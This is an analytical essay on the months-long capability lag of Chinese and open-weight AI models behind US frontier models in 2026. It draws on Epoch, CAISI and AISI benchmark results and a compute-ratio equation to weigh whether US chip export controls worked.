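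Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight and a half months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Interpolating linearly between those two models gives a lag of about seven months.

Epoch AI used a more generous rule to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when that model would have matched the leading closed one. It counted as a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would take the leading models about seven months to gain at their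 recent pace of 14 points a year.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used results from 16 tests to estimate a single ability score for each model. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. GPT-5.5, released a day before V4, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. In July, CAISI (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

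*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results from Epoch's own tests, one on hacking and one on reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

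| Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, general ability | July 2026 | 6 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, open models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

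Headlines about a vanishing gap mostly use percentages. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year and fell to 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. A percentage gap can shrink because both sides are approaching full marks, even when the lag in months stays the same. V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a well-known set of science questions, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on a programming test that CAISI has never published.

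### Why the true gap is probably larger

V4 did worst on tests that its developer could not have seen. It matched American models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but only models about eight months old on CAISI's wider set. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. *How far behind are open models* compares private and public tests more generally and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models off the market, so nobody outside can test them.

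Testing can also understate what Chinese models can do. Testers often run them through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly, and AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

Open models and Chinese models are different groups. Meta's Llama was among the leading open models for much of 2023 and 2024, while Alibaba doesn't release the weights of some of its best models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its average lag for open models from 2023 to October 2025 was only three months. By 2026 the two groups largely coincided, since Kimi K2.6 was open and outscored the closed model Alibaba released the same day.

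A seven-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch finds that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, seven months amounted to 3.5 points, less than half of what it amounts to now.

### How large a lag to expect

It may seem that a country with a seventh of the compute should be further behind than this. But the *Rosetta Stone* equation put even a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute only about eight months behind. With the same estimates for the value of compute and the leaders' yearly progress, the lag for any ratio is:

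Lag in years = 0.168 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ 0.55

| Compute ratio | Basis | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ChinaTalk's total | 6.6 months |
| 10 | The same, without rented chips | 8.4 months |
| 16 | 80,000 Hours' ratio | 10 months |
| 21 | Only chips made by Chinese companies | 11 months |

The first line is very close to the measured lag, though some of the agreement must be luck. The equation describes the training compute of individual models, so applying it to countries assumes that the best developer on each side gets the same share of the national stock and uses equally good methods. The value of 0.168 is also uncertain enough that the true figures could be half or twice as large. Still, a lag of about half a year fits the belief that compute drives capability at least as well as the belief that it doesn't.

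The last line shows how much the leaks may have mattered. China got two-thirds of its compute from foreign companies, through legal sales, smuggling or rental. If Chinese developers had only been able to use domestic chips, the equation would put them 11 months behind instead of six or seven.

### Catching up with last year's models

The compute ratio between individual models can be much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, about the same as Grok 4 six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, better methods explain a factor of less than three. Much of the rest must be due to Grok 4's unusually large compute use for its score. Distillation may also explain some of the gap, since Anthropic's logs link Moonshot to millions of exchanges with Claude.

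Efficiency and distillation mostly help a developer reach levels that others have already passed, so a follower can stay close behind for years without overtaking the leader. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Moonshot's next model was about six months behind overall, less in post-training and more in pre-training, as one would expect if post-training is easier to copy.

K3's results were also uneven. In a joint British and American test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason, which fits with Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's hacking ability is based on this one test.

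### Experiments and customers

Test scores may not show most of the harm a chip shortage does. Cunningham thinks the final training run may be a fifth or less of the compute a developer uses on a model, and trials and post-training use the rest. ChinaTalk guesses that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100e-hours a year on training, including research. Grok 4 alone took an estimated 246 million. ChinaTalk based its figure largely on DeepSeek's disclosures about V3, so it could be well off, but it would have to be several times too low for the two countries to look evenly matched.

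AI companies also need chips to serve their customers. When DeepSeek's app topped the download charts in January 2025, the company lacked the capacity to serve the new users and its growth soon stalled, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. DeepSeek acknowledged at the time that limited access to chips was holding it back. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek said it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models.

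These statements are somewhat credible, because a company that admits it can't serve its customers is likely to lose them. But a shortage of chips is a more flattering excuse than weaker research. Jensen Huang has argued instead that China already has enough compute for frontier AI and can simply connect more chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that total compute doesn't reflect large differences in chip quality. Developers need their best chips for training, so China could have plenty of compute for serving users and still have too little to train the next model.

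### No China without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's progress with the progress it would have made if it had been free to buy chips. The next best comparison would be with China before the controls, but Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the controls began.

Part of the lag would probably exist even without American export controls. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 came from the United States, although developers in Britain, France and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout. American companies also had more money. The Next Web (2026) discusses a Stanford report in which American AI spending is 23 times China's, though it cautions that the ratio may overstate the difference. Beijing also hindered Chinese developers by pressing them to use Huawei's chips and holding back imports of Nvidia's H200.

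The two groups also influenced each other, which would spoil even a well-designed experiment. Chinese developers trained on answers from American models, and American developers could use the methods DeepSeek published.

Modelling can stand in for the missing comparison, if one trusts its assumptions. IFP, which favours controls, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. It estimated that selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell, would cut that ratio to less than four, and that sales of similar chips by every American company could put China slightly ahead. In the equation above, a ratio of 21 to 49 gives a lag of 11 to 14 months, and a ratio of four gives a lag of five months. Strict controls would then make China's lag six to nine months longer than B30A sales would,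 provided Beijing would let the chips in.

### Rhodium's test of American assumptions

Early in 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, the research firm Rhodium Group examined five assumptions behind American policy. Two have held up fairly well. One was that controls would hold back Chinese chip production and widen the American lead in hardware. Rhodium doubted this because Dutch and Japanese firms still serviced SMIC's machines, but Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. The other was that AI would need a surge in power supply, and it did.

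The other three fared worse. Washington expected to confine Chinese competition to China, but by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US congressional commission. It expected to set conditions on the rest of the world's access to chips, then dropped the rule meant to do so. It also expected to stop rivals from free-riding on American research, but distillation has made that very difficult.

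Rhodium also identified a future test. American officials believed the effect of the controls would become clearer as Blackwell chips replaced older ones outside China, which Rhodium expected by 2026. The measured lags did not clearly widen through October, but Chinese developers could legally rent Blackwells for nearly all of that time, so the test never really took place.

### Two verdicts

The best argument that the controls worked is that they kept China short of compute. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even if Huawei made far more chips than anyone expected, its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. China never took the lead, its best-known developer couldn't serve its own flagship model widely, and most of its compute came from foreign companies. On this view, Chinese models are close behind because Washington left gaps in the controls,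 and closing those gaps would slow China down. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, sees early signs of this. He reports that the lag may reach nine months under the new rental rules and stronger defences against distillation, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed a release.

Those who think the controls failed can point to how little a half-year lead achieves. Chinese developers publish most of their models, so a dangerous ability that appears in an American model is available to anyone in the world some months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), with reporting from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a trial in which seven models built a website for an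 imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The task was too easy to show which model was better, but many customers need nothing harder. Cunningham concludes that controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models and what they pay, rather than whether they can build them.

The evidence fits a real but limited effect. Chinese developers have fewer chips than they would like for running experiments and serving customers, and their models probably arrive some months later than they otherwise would. By the arithmetic above, even a perfect embargo would gain the United States about a year. A better test may begin on February 17, 2027, the licence deadline for data centres that already rent to Chinese companies. If Washington refuses most of those licences and a year or two later the lag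 is still six or seven months, compute will have mattered less than the equation implies.
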